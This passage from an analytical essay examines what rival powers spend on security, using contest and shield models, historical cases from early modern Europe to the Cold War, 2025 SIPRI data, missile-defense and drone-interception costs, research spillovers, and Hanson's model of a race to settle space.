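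Bressler and colleagues also find that states can be better off when offense is very strong than when neither side is favored. Wars are then more likely, but they are shorter and use less of each state's resources, and the winner has no rival left to guard against. They cite Japan, where more than a century of war among rival lords ended once new technology and military organization made it possible to conquer and hold large territories. They recommend caution, since leaders have often overestimated the strength of offense. For a lasting pluralistic world, the relevant part of the finding is that a defender's advantage can be large enough to rule out conquest and still leave states spending heavily on arms.

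### When both sides spend more

So far, k has stayed the same however much anyone spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that k can change with spending. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws, growth in spending helps offense when spending is low and defense when it is high.

A toy example shows how this can happen with software. A program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. Each side has the same chance p of finding any given flaw, and the defender repairs the ones it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which average 100 × p × (1 − p). That is about one flaw when both sides search little (p = 0.01), 25 when p = 0.5, and about one again when p = 0.99, because the defender has repaired nearly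 all of them.

Defense might therefore be very strong in a mature civilization with vast resources, provided that both sides keep searching. But if both sides in the example searched less, so that p fell from 0.99 to 0.9, the number of usable flaws would rise from about one to nine. Two powers that agreed to halve their security budgets might end up less secure, even if both kept the agreement.

A defender's spending can also give the attacker a reason to spend more. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models attackers and defenders who invest in AI for cybersecurity. An attacker's investment makes its attacks stronger and also reduces the value of the defender's tools, because the attacker studies those tools and learns to evade them. The more tools the defender has deployed, the more the attacker gains from learning to evade them.

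Bono proves that under certain conditions this race converges to a single steady state, wherever the two sides start. If the attacker adapts weakly, it gives up at a moderate level of defense, as in Ebel and Mitra's model. If it adapts strongly, both sides keep investing heavily, and in Bono's words the race "settles into a costly steady state".

Bono thinks this problem would outlast any particular technology, because an attacker can adapt in real time while a defender has to repair a working system without breaking it. Technological maturity might therefore not end it. But his attackers are criminals and intruders who face no conquest or retaliation, so his model fits permanent low-level raiding better than war between great powers.

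### What raises the bill

All these costs assume one attacker, one thing to protect, and a defender that knows the threat it faces. In the second model, dividing wealth among many sites does not in itself raise the total cost, because ten vaults that each hold a tenth of V need a tenth of the protection each. But protecting ten entrances to a single vault costs ten times as much if each needs its own shield, since an attacker has to get through only one. With k at 100, the cost rises from 1% of V to 10%.

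In Bono's model, the effect of adding entrances depends largely on whether what a defender learns at one entrance helps it at the others. If the information carries over fully, the number of entrances makes no difference to the relative effectiveness of attack and defense. If none of it carries over and the defender has to spread its effort thinly, the protection at each entrance falls toward zero as the number of entrances grows.

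Deterring extra attackers takes little extra spending if they all face the same shield, because each of them finds the attack unprofitable. Spending rises when they come from different directions. With k at 100, a power with nine neighbors spends 1% of V if one shield protects against them all and 9% if every border needs its own. A strong shield may also send an attacker to a weaker neighbor, which then has to strengthen its own shield. Bono argues, without deriving it formally, that defenders in this position spend too much on private protection and too little on sharing what they know about attackers.

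Uncertainty about the defender's advantage, k, can greatly increase what a defender spends. Suppose a defender is 90% sure that k is 1,000 but sees a 10% chance that its rival has found a weakness that reduces k to 10. If it were certain that k was 1,000, it would spend 0.1% of V. Given its doubt, it should spend 2.5%, which is 25 times as much. If the chance of a hidden weakness is 20%, it should spend 10%, the same as if it were certain of the weakness. This fits Jervis's remark about redundant nuclear forces, since most of that money went on unlikely contingencies.

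A defender may also be wrong about what its rival wants or has saved. The more an attacker values the prize, the more it takes to deter it, so a rival that values the prize at ten times V takes ten times as much spending to deter. And if a patient rival could secretly save ten years of output for a single attack, a state with a k of 100 would have to arm as if its k were 10, spending 13% of its resources instead of 1%. The defender's shields, meanwhile, wear out and need replacing every year, whether or not an attack comes.

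Better information about motives would help, but a strong defense can make it harder to get. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) argues that a defensive advantage encourages all states to adopt defensive arms, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to prove its intentions. Jervis was more hopeful that satisfied states could recognize one another by their weapons, though he noted that aggressors want fortifications too. Hitler, for example, built a line of forts in the west, and his foreign minister expected it to give Germany more freedom to act in Central Europe.

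Some defenses help an attacker. In 1973, Egypt relied on air defenses covering the battlefield when it attacked Israel. Under nuclear deterrence, even protecting cities can be an offensive measure, because a state safe from retaliation could strike first without fear. Jervis points out that missiles on submarines avoid much of this trouble. They are a poor weapon against other submarines, so each side can decide how many it needs with little regard to how many the other has.

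In the second model, suppose half of every unit spent on shields also works as a weapon, and two powers have equal shields. With k at 100, either could attack without spending more and would win with a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 100), or roughly 0.5%. If both double their shields, the probability stays the same. Only something outside the contest, such as the certainty of retaliation, would make such an attack unattractive.

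States have sometimes restricted fortifications because they can also support an attack. In the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. The World Peace Foundation points out that the ban on new fortifications benefited Japan by limiting outside powers' ability to project force in the region. A fortified island would have protected its garrison but also served as a base within reach of Japan.

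## What states have spent on security

In the contest models, rivals put anywhere from 1% to 95% of their resources into arms, depending on the inputs. In 2025 the world's governments spent 2.5% of output on their militaries, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026). That is low for a world of nearly two hundred independent states, and older records contain much higher figures. All of this evidence comes from a world that was not technologically mature and where conquest was possible, so it bears only indirectly on a permanent armed peace.

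### Kings at war

The economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), treats the wars of early modern Europe as a tournament. Two rulers want a prize worth P. To compete, a ruler must first pay a fixed cost b for an army, a navy and the tax offices to fund them. Each ruler then decides how much effort to put into the war, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort, as in a Tullock contest with a decisiveness of 1.

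Evenly matched rulers each spend a quarter of the prize and win half the time, so each can expect to gain P/4 − b, where P is the prize and b is the fixed cost. If P is 100, they fight only when the fixed cost is below 25. If one ruler has to pay three times as much as the other for the same effort, its expected gain before the fixed cost falls to P/16, and it fights only when the fixed cost is below 6.25. The model predicts heavy spending among rulers with similar costs and less where one is clearly stronger.

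Hoffman uses the model mainly to explain why European weapons improved so quickly, but it also shows why rulers fought so often. A victorious ruler gained glory, territory or trade, while his subjects paid most of the costs. Kings of major powers seldom lost their thrones because of defeat abroad.

Hoffman puts the military's share of the great powers' budgets at 40 to 80 percent, and higher still with war debts and subsidies to allies. These shares are similar to those in the contest models, where two equal rivals with a decisiveness of 1 spend half of what they contest. But most early modern governments collected less than about a tenth of national output. A king who collected 8 percent of output in taxes and spent 60 percent of that on war used about 5 percent of the country's output. Britain taxed more effectively than most of its rivals, and its military spending reached a tenth of output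 or somewhat more in the large wars of the eighteenth century.

Modern governments collect far more than early modern kings did and spend most of it on other things. In 2025 the average government devoted 6.9% of its spending to the military, according to SIPRI. Early modern kings may have spent a small share of output on war mainly because they could not collect more.

The great powers were at war in most years of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, so their budgets also paid for fighting. The figures are therefore poor evidence of what their kings would have spent to keep a peace.

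### Siena's walls

In the 1490s French cannon knocked down the tall, thin walls of Italian towns within days. Italian engineers responded with low, thick walls backed by earth, and with angular bastions from which defenders could fire along the face of the neighboring wall. Attackers usually had to dig trenches for months or starve the town out. The new fortifications gave defenders a large advantage but were expensive. Geoffrey Parker reports in *The Military Revolution* (1988) that a plan to surround Rome with eighteen bastions ended in 1542, after a single one had cost 44,000 ducats. At that price all eighteen would have cost nearly 800,000.

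Siena is Parker's best-known example of a state that ruined itself by spending on fortifications. The republic threw out a Spanish garrison in 1552, accepted French protection and began to modernize its defenses. When a Florentine and imperial army attacked in 1554, the new fortifications were unfinished, and Siena had spent so much on them that it could not pay for an army to relieve the city. It surrendered in 1555 and lost its independence.

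The dates and the outcome are right, but the lesson is too simple. A relief army did exist. The French paid for much of it, and Piero Strozzi, a Florentine exile, commanded it until the besiegers destroyed it at Marciano in August 1554. Siena held out until the following April, when hunger forced it to surrender, and some of its citizens kept a republic going in the hill town of Montalcino until 1559. Building walls probably left Siena more dependent on French money, but the lost battle and the lack of food contributed more to its defeat. The siege better supports the view that a wall alone doesn't make an attack hopeless if the attacker can wait outside it.

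The fortresses also show how size affects the cost of defense. In the simple shield model, the share of wealth a defender must spend is the same for rich and poor. But a town has to wall its whole perimeter, and the perimeter grows more slowly than the area inside. A round town of one square kilometer needs about 3.5 kilometers of wall, and one of four square kilometers needs about 7. If both are equally crowded and wealthy, and need equally strong walls, the larger town pays half as much per inhabitant. Small powers are therefore at a disadvantage wherever defense means guarding a perimeter.

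### The Cold War and the peace dividend

The Cold War is the closest historical case to two powers that could not conquer each other. The United States spent about 14% of its output on defense in 1953, during the Korean War; about 9% in 1968, during the Vietnam War; and about 6% in the mid-1980s, when it was rearming but not fighting a large war.

Soviet spending is much harder to measure, because the state set its own prices and kept most of its military budget secret. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending, from 6–8% of output to 11–13%, largely because it had underestimated what Soviet weapons cost to make. Its later estimates for the 1980s reached 15–17%. The Soviet Union had a much smaller economy than the United States, so matching American forces took a larger share of its output.

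The American share fell partly because the country grew richer. Its economy nearly tripled between 1953 and the mid-1980s, so 6% of output at the end bought at least as much as 14% had at the start. This conflicts with the shield model, in which growing richer doesn't lower the share. China's recent record fits the model better. Its military spending rose by 62% in real terms between 2016 and 2025, according to SIPRI, but stayed at an estimated 1.7% of output.

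After the Soviet Union collapsed, American military spending fell to about 3% of output by the end of the 1990s. World military spending fell from between 3% and 4% of output in the late 1980s to a little over 2%. An inflation-adjusted chart of SIPRI's data, reproduced in Conversable Economist's *snapshots of global defense spending* (2026), shows the drop. The money freed for other uses became known as the peace dividend.

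The size of the peace dividend depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the United States still spent 6% of output on defense, it would be spending roughly $900 billion a year more. But its share had begun to fall before 1991, and some of the later fall might have happened anyway. A wider estimate includes the effect on growth. *The Peace Dividend* (1996), an International Monetary Fund study by Malcolm Knight, Norman Loayza and Delano Villanueva, found that military spending slows growth by reducing investment and distorting the use of resources, and concluded that the cuts of the late 1980s could raise output substantially in the long run. Such estimates come from comparing countries, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of military budgets from the effect of the dangers that led to them.

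The United States and the Soviet Union reached some important arms agreements, but the largest cuts in military spending behind the peace dividend followed the Soviet Union's breakup. In a world where no power can fall to the others, savings on that scale would need some other cause.

### What the world spends now

The world's governments spent $2,887 billion on their militaries in 2025, or $352 per person. SIPRI reports that spending rose for the eleventh year in a row, that it had grown by 41% in real terms since 2016, and that its share of world output had risen from 2.2% to 2.5%, the highest since 2009. Five countries (the United States, China, Russia, Germany and India) accounted for 58% of the total.

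US military spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, mostly because Congress approved no new financial military aid for Ukraine. Spending in the rest of the world rose by 9.2%. According to SIPRI, cited in Business Today's *Global military spending hits record $2.89 trillion*, US spending could rise to $1.5 trillion in 2027 if Congress accepts the president's budget proposal. NATO members have agreed to a target of 5% of output by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core military spending and the rest for related purposes such as protecting infrastructure.

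Targets of this kind give governments a reason to relabel civilian projects. Italy reportedly tried to count the cost of a bridge to Sicily as defense spending. SIPRI's totals cover armed forces, military pensions, research and aid to other countries' militaries, but leave out civil defense, veterans' benefits, ordinary policing and the destruction caused by war. The 2.5% figure therefore understates L, the share of resources lost to rivalry, in some respects, though it may overstate L in others because some military spending has civilian uses.

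### The price of a missile shield

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defense of the whole United States against missile attack, a project now called Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system broadly matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. About 60% of that would pay for interceptors in orbit.

TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate* reports an estimate that the United States would need 7,800 interceptors in orbit to get two shots at each of ten enemy missiles. That requires about 20 interceptors within reach of a launch site at all times. To reach a missile during the three to five minutes its engines burn, they have to orbit at only 300 to 500 kilometers, and satellites that low can't stay above one place. The interceptors would cost an average of $22 million each, and air drag would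 bring each one down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000 satellites and $743 billion.

For that money the orbital layer could engage ten missiles at once, at about $74 billion per missile. If an attacker's missile costs $500 million, including its silo and crew for the same 20 years, the defense costs about 150 times as much as the weapons it can stop. Cheaper launches would help little, because the estimate already assumes a low launch price and launches make up less than 5% of the layer's cost.

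CBO's analysts add that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with their existing nuclear forces, and might build more missiles anyway. In the shield model, a ratio like this puts the defender's advantage k far below 1, where a defender does better to accept some risk than to buy complete protection, which costs much more than the threat of retaliation.

The $1.2 trillion cost is still small next to the American economy. Over 20 years, it comes to about $60 billion a year, or a fifth of 1% of output. Defense One (2026) reports that the total falls to $448 billion without the orbital interceptors, though the system would then not meet the president's order.

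Nobody outside the Pentagon knows what it will build for Golden Dome, which it estimates will cost $185 billion through 2035. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, objects that outside analysts take the cost of older systems and multiply it, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). At a Senate hearing in September 2026, covered in MeriTalk's *Sen King*, David Mosher, who directs CBO's national security analysis, said his office had not priced the Pentagon's design. He said the true cost could be higher or lower than $1.2 trillion, depending on what the Pentagon builds.

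### Cheap drones and expensive interceptors

In recent wars, defenders have often used expensive interceptors against cheap weapons. The prices below are rough published estimates, and some could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

| Weapon | Price | Interceptor | Price | Interceptor's price as a multiple of the weapon's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rocket from Gaza | under $1,000 | Iron Dome missile (Israel) | $50,000 | over 50 |
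| Shahed long-range drone | $35,000 | Patriot PAC-3 missile | $4 million | about 115 |
| Shahed long-range drone | $35,000 | Ukrainian interceptor drone | $3,000 | about 0.1 |
| Iskander ballistic missile | $3 million | Patriot PAC-3 missile | $4 million | about 1.3 |

Whether a shot is worth taking depends on what the incoming weapon would hit as well as on these ratios. If a $35,000 drone has an even chance of doing $10 million of damage to a power station, a $4 million missile that reliably stops it saves money on average. Iron Dome saves missiles by ignoring rockets that will land on open ground.

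The cost ratio matters more when attacks continue. Shooting down 100 drones a night with one Patriot missile each would cost about $146 billion a year, far more than the $84 billion Ukraine spent on its entire military in 2025. Using interceptor drones would cost about $330 million a year, even if each hit took three of them. Within a few years, interceptor drones turned an unaffordable exchange into one that favors the defender, and another invention could reverse that.

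The director of Golden Dome warned senators that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats can't work over the long term, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. Countries can run short of munitions as well as money. Breaking Defense's *Iran war costs* reports that after the American war with Iran, CBO judged that rebuilding US munitions stocks would take at least five years.

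CBO's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* estimates that a full set of radars, jammers and interceptors against small drones costs about $74 million for one military base, plus $5 million a year to support it. The equipment lasts four or five years, and equipping a hundred bases costs a hundred times as much as equipping one. Splitting forces among ten bases raises the cost of defending them, because a base of a given size needs about the same number of radars whatever it contains. In the shield model, by contrast, splitting a fortune among ten vaults doesn't raise the cost.

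### Why the shares are so low

In the guns-or-butter model with a decisiveness of 1, spending is as low as today's 2.5% only if each of two rivals can reach just 5% of the other's output, or each of ten rivals about 3%. In the shield model, 2.5% corresponds to a k of 40. These values were fitted to the data, so they don't confirm either model, but they show how far the world is from a free-for-all over everything people produce.

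Secure borders are probably the largest part of the explanation. Ukraine spent an estimated 3.7% of its output on its military in 2016 and 40% in 2025, after Russia's full-scale invasion put the whole country at risk. That is not far below the 50% the model gives for two rivals with everything exposed, although the comparison is loose because foreign partners also gave Ukraine $52 billion in budget support. Poland, which borders both Russia and Ukraine, raised its spending from 1.9% to 4.5%. Switzerland spends 0.8% and Mexico 0.7%.

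Other research supports the idea that most states no longer expect conquest. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that states very rarely disappeared through force after 1945, though this had been common before. She credits a norm against conquest, backed by the United States. Some economists suggest conquest also declined because modern wealth, which depends on skills and willing workers, is hard to loot. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) weakens that argument by showing that ruthless occupiers, including Nazi Germany in Western Europe, extracted a great deal from industrial societies.

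The evidence that nuclear deterrence lowers military spending is more mixed. Jervis observed in 1978 that deterring a direct attack with nuclear weapons is cheap, and it still is. An official projection from 2025 puts the cost of American nuclear forces at about $95 billion a year over the decade to 2034, or roughly 0.3% of output. But nuclear powers don't spend noticeably less on their militaries as a whole. By SIPRI's figures, military spending is 3.1% of output in the United States, 7.5% in Russia, 2.9% in Pakistan and 2.0% in France, compared with 1.9% in Italy and 1.4% in Japan, which have no nuclear weapons of their own. Most American military spending goes on conventional forces that protect allies and influence disputes far from home, which matches Fearon's point that states arm for bargaining as well as survival.

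Alliances save money by reducing the number of separate rivals and by letting members share protection. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) that small members tend to spend too little, because a large ally will protect them in its own interest. NATO's spending in 2016 fits this well. The United States spent 3.4% of output on its military, while Italy spent 1.3% and Germany and Spain 1.1%. Military spending in Europe has since doubled in real terms, which SIPRI attributes mainly to the war in Ukraine and to doubts about the American guarantee. Because the war and the doubts came within a few years of each other, it is impossible to tell from the increase how much of the earlier saving came from the alliance and how much from a safer region.

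Trade gives states something to lose from war, but its effect on military budgets is uncertain. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, in *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), found that two countries are less likely to fight if they trade more with each other, but more likely to fight if they trade more with the rest of the world, because they then depend less on each other. Germany bought much of its gas from Russia until 2022, but this did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine. China and the United States trade heavily with each other, yet China's military spending has risen for 31 consecutive years.

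## What security spending gives back

SIPRI counts spending on laboratories and artillery shells in the same total, although a laboratory may produce something civilians can use. A civilian benefit from security spending is a spillover, and it lowers L, the share of resources lost to rivalry. If a power spends 10% of its output on security and gets back benefits worth 2% of output, its net loss is 8%.

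The civilian benefits of security spending have to be compared with what the same money would otherwise have bought. An airline may profit from an engine designed for a bomber, but the engineers could have designed an airliner's engine instead.

### Military research and private research

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, first released in 2019 and published in 2025, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen estimated that a 10% increase in government-funded research leads to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. Where the government and private firms each pay for half the research, that means 50 to 60 cents of private money for each extra public dollar. Economists call this crowding in, the opposite of crowding out, in which public spending displaces private spending. The estimates come from data on industries in the rich countries of the OECD and on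 French firms. Governments often fund research in industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison would credit public funding with growth that was coming anyway. To try to avoid this, the published version uses predicted changes in defense research, which should depend more on military plans than on an industry's prospects. Moretti and colleagues also found that the extra private research raised productivity, and that firms in the same industry abroad did more research too.

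During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development funded much of the American work on radar and penicillin. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used data on every invention the agency funded. They found that the funding helped create clusters of high-tech firms and jobs across the country, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s. They think this happened because inventors and firms benefit from being near one another and because growth leads to more growth. But a cluster can draw people away from other places, so not all of its growth is a gain for the country.

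The race to the Moon gives less support to the idea of spillovers. At its peak NASA received over 0.7% of American output and employed more than 400,000 people, most of them through contractors. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) studied the effect on manufacturing. They used declassified CIA estimates of the Soviet program to list the technologies a space program needs, then searched American patents from before 1958 for the counties and industries that already specialized in them. NASA was in a hurry and bought from these places, which gave them a windfall that had little to do with their economic prospects.

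Output, employment and investment grew faster in places with NASA contractors than elsewhere. In a 2023 draft, Kantor and Whalley estimated that each dollar of NASA contracts raised manufacturing output by about $1.60, roughly the same as ordinary government spending. They detected no productivity gains among neighboring firms, though their method would miss any that came through universities, NASA's own research centers or industries other than manufacturing. In the published version, they call the program's economic effects "only modest". Kantor, quoted by Florida State University (2026), said the geopolitical benefits were real but the economic ones were narrower than people often assume.

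The most favorable evidence comes from *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending* (Antolin-Diaz and Surico, 2025), which used 125 years of American data to follow the economy for 15 years after unexpected news about military spending. Output rose by about a dollar per dollar spent at first, and by less than that over the next several years. Taken at face value, the estimates imply a gain of $1.70 to $2 per dollar spent over the full 15 years. These totals include the military purchases themselves, so anything above a dollar is a gain for everyone else.

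The 15-year estimate should not be taken at face value. It is imprecise, averaging 1.77 in the main version with a standard deviation of about 0.66. Including either World War or the Korean War is enough to produce the result, but when Antolin-Diaz and Surico leave out all three, the long-run effects become small and statistically insignificant. The United States fought those wars mostly abroad and kept its factories intact, unlike many of the other countries involved. Antolin-Diaz and Surico also attribute the long-run gains to a shift in government spending toward research, and they find that an increase in public research has even larger and more persistent effects than military spending.

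### Crowding out and the civilian alternative

Antolin-Diaz and Surico also found that a military buildup crowds out private consumption, private investment and patents in the first years, and that all three rise only later. A country that starts a new buildup every few years might spend much of its time in that early decline.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, are more skeptical about military research. They classified every significant change in the research budgets of five big federal agencies since the Second World War. About five years after an increase in defense research, the stock of private research was up by as much as 85 cents per public dollar, which fits the crowding in that Moretti and colleagues found. Over longer periods, it was down by as much as 88 cents. They found little evidence that defense research produced lasting productivity gains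 within 15 years, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule such gains out.

They found much higher returns from civilian research, 140% to 210%. In their estimates, increasing the stock of civilian public research by 1% raises business output by about 0.06%, and that stock averages 3.9% of national output. An extra dollar of this research therefore adds about $1.50 (0.06/0.039) to output each year while the knowledge stays useful.

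Secrecy is one likely reason for the gap between military and civilian research, since engineers can't build on results they aren't allowed to see. The kind of research also differs. Up to 66 cents of each extra dollar for defense research goes to developing particular products, while up to 32 cents of each extra civilian dollar goes to basic science. The gap itself is uncertain, and other estimates find no clear difference between the two.

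NASA complicates the comparison because Fieldhouse and Mertens count it as civilian, and it received most of the extra money in their data. They estimated about the same rise in national productivity when they used only NASA's budget changes as when they left NASA out. So research that governments fund because of a rivalry can apparently raise productivity as much as other research. Whether the work is open and basic may matter more than why a government funds it.

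Suppose a power spends 10 units on security, including 1 on research that benefits civilians as much as the best civilian research would. A peaceful world could have spent 1 unit on equally good research and kept the other 9. Research spillovers can therefore offset at most a tenth of this power's security spending.

A peaceful world might not have paid for the research. NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, in 2021 dollars, because Americans were afraid of falling behind the Soviet Union. Its share of federal spending fell from 4.4% to 1.9% by 1970, after the Moon landing. If only fear gets research funded, the spillovers deserve more credit than the example gives them. But L compares rivalry with a world that uses its resources well, and a legislature can fund science without an enemy, as Congress did when it made the National Institutes of Health a huge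 research funder.

### Factories, roads and protection against nature

Most security spending pays for soldiers, equipment and bases. Fieldhouse and Mertens note that there is little evidence that military equipment and structures raise private productivity, and economists conventionally assume they don't. In Hoffman's account, the wars of European kings improved weapons quickly, but better weapons did little for farming.

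Some security spending also benefits civilians. Merchants can use a naval harbor, and the American military built and still runs GPS, the satellite network that guides civilian ships and phones. Spare factory capacity can have civilian uses too. A shipyard that can build ten warships a year but builds two is mostly idle. If it uses the spare capacity to build ferries, the country gets the ferries and loses only the time needed to switch back in an emergency. This works for general-purpose equipment but poorly for a plant that can make only missile warheads.

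Some defenses, like Wiblin's lasers, also protect against natural dangers, so a peaceful civilization would pay for part of them anyway. The share depends on the danger. An asteroid big enough to cause a mass extinction hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years. If a civilization valued its survival at a thousand years of output, the expected loss from such asteroids would be 0.001% of output a year. In the model of two patient powers, each spends 1% of its resources on arms when the defender's advantage k is 100, a thousand times as much. Epidemics, storms and accidents are far more common and justify more spending, but missile interceptors do little against an epidemic.

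Spreading people and industry over several sites has a similar limit. If each site has a 1% chance of being destroyed by natural causes in a century, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing two given sites is one in ten thousand, and for three it is one in a million. A hundredth site would therefore add little protection against natural disasters, but it might be worth building against an enemy that can target every site.

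Some spillovers are harmful. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test and left thousands of fragments in orbit that endanger other countries' satellites as well as its own.

### When arming pays for part of itself

Spillovers also affect how much rivals choose to spend. Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, study contests in which the side that invests more wins and both sides pay. They use "spillover" differently, to mean the effect of a rival's effort on the value of the prize. In their "war of investment", the winner gets the prize and benefits from any capital it has left over, so it recovers part of its outlay. They suggest this as a model of defense spending in the Cold War.

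In a worked example by Betto and Thomas, the winner's reward grows with its lead. If the basic prize is worth 0.5, two identical rivals invest a combined 0.59 or so on average, compared with 0.50 if the prize were fixed. The extra investment uses up the whole gain from recovery, so each rival still expects no net gain.

Betto and Thomas let only the winner recover anything, whereas a country that develops a useful engine keeps it even if it loses. The simpler models from earlier can cover that case. Let each side get back a share r of whatever it spends on arms, win or lose. In the Tullock contest a unit of arms then really costs 1 − r, and each of n rivals spends

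x = m(n − 1)V / (n²(1 − r)).

Each rival's cost after recovery, (1 − r)x, is m(n − 1)V/n², the same as with no recovery. The rivals arm more because arming is cheaper, and the extra arms cancel the savings. The table gives results for two rivals and a recovery of one-fifth. The prize is worth 100 in the Tullock contest and the shield model, each side has 100 units of resources in the guns-or-butter model, and m is 1.

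| Model | Spent per side | Recovered | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock contest, no recovery | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Tullock contest, both recover a fifth | 31.25 | 6.25 | 25 |
| Guns or butter, no recovery | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Guns or butter, both recover a fifth | 62.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Shields (k = 100), no recovery | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shields, only the defender recovers a fifth | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shields, attacker would recover a fifth too | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

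The shield rows show the defender's spending and one way the saving can last. Once a defender has made attack unprofitable, it gains nothing from more shields, so it has no reason to buy extra when they get cheaper. But if attack weapons also have civilian uses, attacking gets cheaper too, and the defender loses the saving because it needs stronger shields. Civilian uses for sensors and shelters are therefore worth more than civilian uses for missiles.

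The saving also remains if a power ignores the benefit when it decides how much to arm. The private research abroad that Moretti and colleagues found is an example. A government has no reason to buy more weapons because foreign firms learn from its laboratories, so this benefit lowers the total loss without encouraging anyone to arm, though secrecy blocks it. Politicians do seem to count benefits at home, since they often defend military budgets by pointing to jobs and new technology. The models assume that budgets respond fully to such benefits, but how far they really do is uncertain.

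### After the last discovery

Research can produce spillovers only while there are discoveries left to make. At technological maturity nearly all discoveries have been made, so the return on research, military or civilian, falls toward zero. Antolin-Diaz and Surico cite estimates that new technology takes 6 to 17 years on average to spread, so the last benefits would run out soon after the last inventions. A power that had reached maturity but was not sure of it might keep its military laboratories open as a hedge, and that spending would produce no inventions for civilians.

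Even the spillovers from before maturity look smaller over a long enough period. If Bostrom's conjecture is right and every possible technology arrives eventually, rivalry changes only the date. Suppose an arms race brings a whole set of inventions forward by 20 years, and that they raise output by 10%. The gain is 20 years of an extra tenth, or two years' output. A permanent defense bill of 1% uses up that much in 200 years and then goes on. (An early start is worth more if something valuable is slipping out of reach in the meantime, or if civilization might collapse before the inventions arrived.)

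Defense equipment can keep its civilian uses even after research stops producing useful discoveries. A sensor network that detects missiles can also track comets and guide freighters, and spare power plants and workshops are useful after any large accident. But a military network has to find objects that an enemy has tried to hide, so a peaceful civilization could probably manage with a much smaller one.

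## The race to claim unsettled space

The contest formula gives a sense of how much a strong defense can sharpen the race for unowned space. Suppose two powers want an empty star system worth 100. If the power that lands second could still seize the system two times in five, landing first is worth 60 and landing second is worth 40, so they are racing over a difference of 20. If nobody can dislodge the first arrival, they are racing over the whole 100. In a Tullock contest between two rivals with a decisiveness of 1, they would together spend 10 on the race in the first case and 50 in the second. (The 10 leaves out whatever they would spend on fighting over the system afterwards.)

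*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) gives a reason to expect that possession of a star system would be nearly permanent. A civilization that can turn matter into energy could threaten to use up the system rather than surrender it, so an invader that wanted only resources would lose by invading.

### Hanson's wave of settlers

Bostrom's warning about the cosmic commons relies on a model Robin Hanson built to help explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes space as almost empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A "seed" is a ship carrying what it needs to found a colony at an oasis. The colony grows for a while and then uses the resources it has gathered to launch new seeds, most of which break down or hit something on the way.

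Let R be the resources a colony has when it launches, C the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. On average the colony founds

G = R / (C × A)

new colonies. R grows the longer the colony waits. C rises with the speed of the seed and with its hardness, meaning its ability to survive collisions. A rises with distance.

At the leading edge of settlement, every oasis ahead is still empty. Suppose each colony there gathers a million units of resources, launching a seed takes one unit, and one seed in 10,000 survives. Each colony then founds G = 100 others. G won't stay that high, because a colony could launch earlier, or put more resources into each seed to make it faster, and still found two or three others. Its descendants would pull ahead of everyone else's and then face the same choice. The process stops only when G has fallen to 1, since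 a lineage that founds fewer colonies than that dies out. By then the front is moving at the highest speed settlers can sustain, and on average only one of each colony's seeds survives, even if it launches a million.

Making seeds harder to destroy becomes extremely valuable under these conditions. If the danger per light-year is constant, halving it can cut the number of seeds needed for one survivor from a trillion to a million, so settlers at the front would spend up to a million times as much on each seed to achieve that. But a colony that is doubling quickly gains more from another year of growth than from launching a year earlier, so it waits to launch until its growth slows.

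Chance delays cause some lineages to fall behind the front, into regions where seeds often reach oases that are already occupied. These later colonies stay longer at each oasis and increase in number. In Hanson's model they keep their ancestors' preferences, so they still care mainly about keeping up with the front. If launching seeds has slowed growth at an oasis, the settlers left there want to leave as soon as possible.

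Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. Settlers use up whatever supports rapid growth, which might be asteroids with useful elements and plenty of starlight. Collecting most of a star's light, or mining the star itself, might take too long to be worthwhile. Some oases also stay empty for good, because once most are taken, too many seeds would be lost searching for the few that remain to justify the search.

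Hanson doesn't estimate the share of resources that burns, though the title suggests an enormous loss. His model also implies that the slow-burning resources are wasted if nobody stays to use them. Slower settlers with other aims might come later and use them, and Hanson says that leaving out such settlers is perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. If they started from the same place and moved at 79% of the speed of the first wave, they would reach about half as much space (0.79³ ≈ 0.49).

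### Property rights and the number of hops

Hanson assumes that settlers' values vary, that each colony acts on its own, that technology no longer changes, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to work. How much of the available resources settlers burn depends mostly on two further assumptions, that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases and that settlement advances through many generations of colonies.

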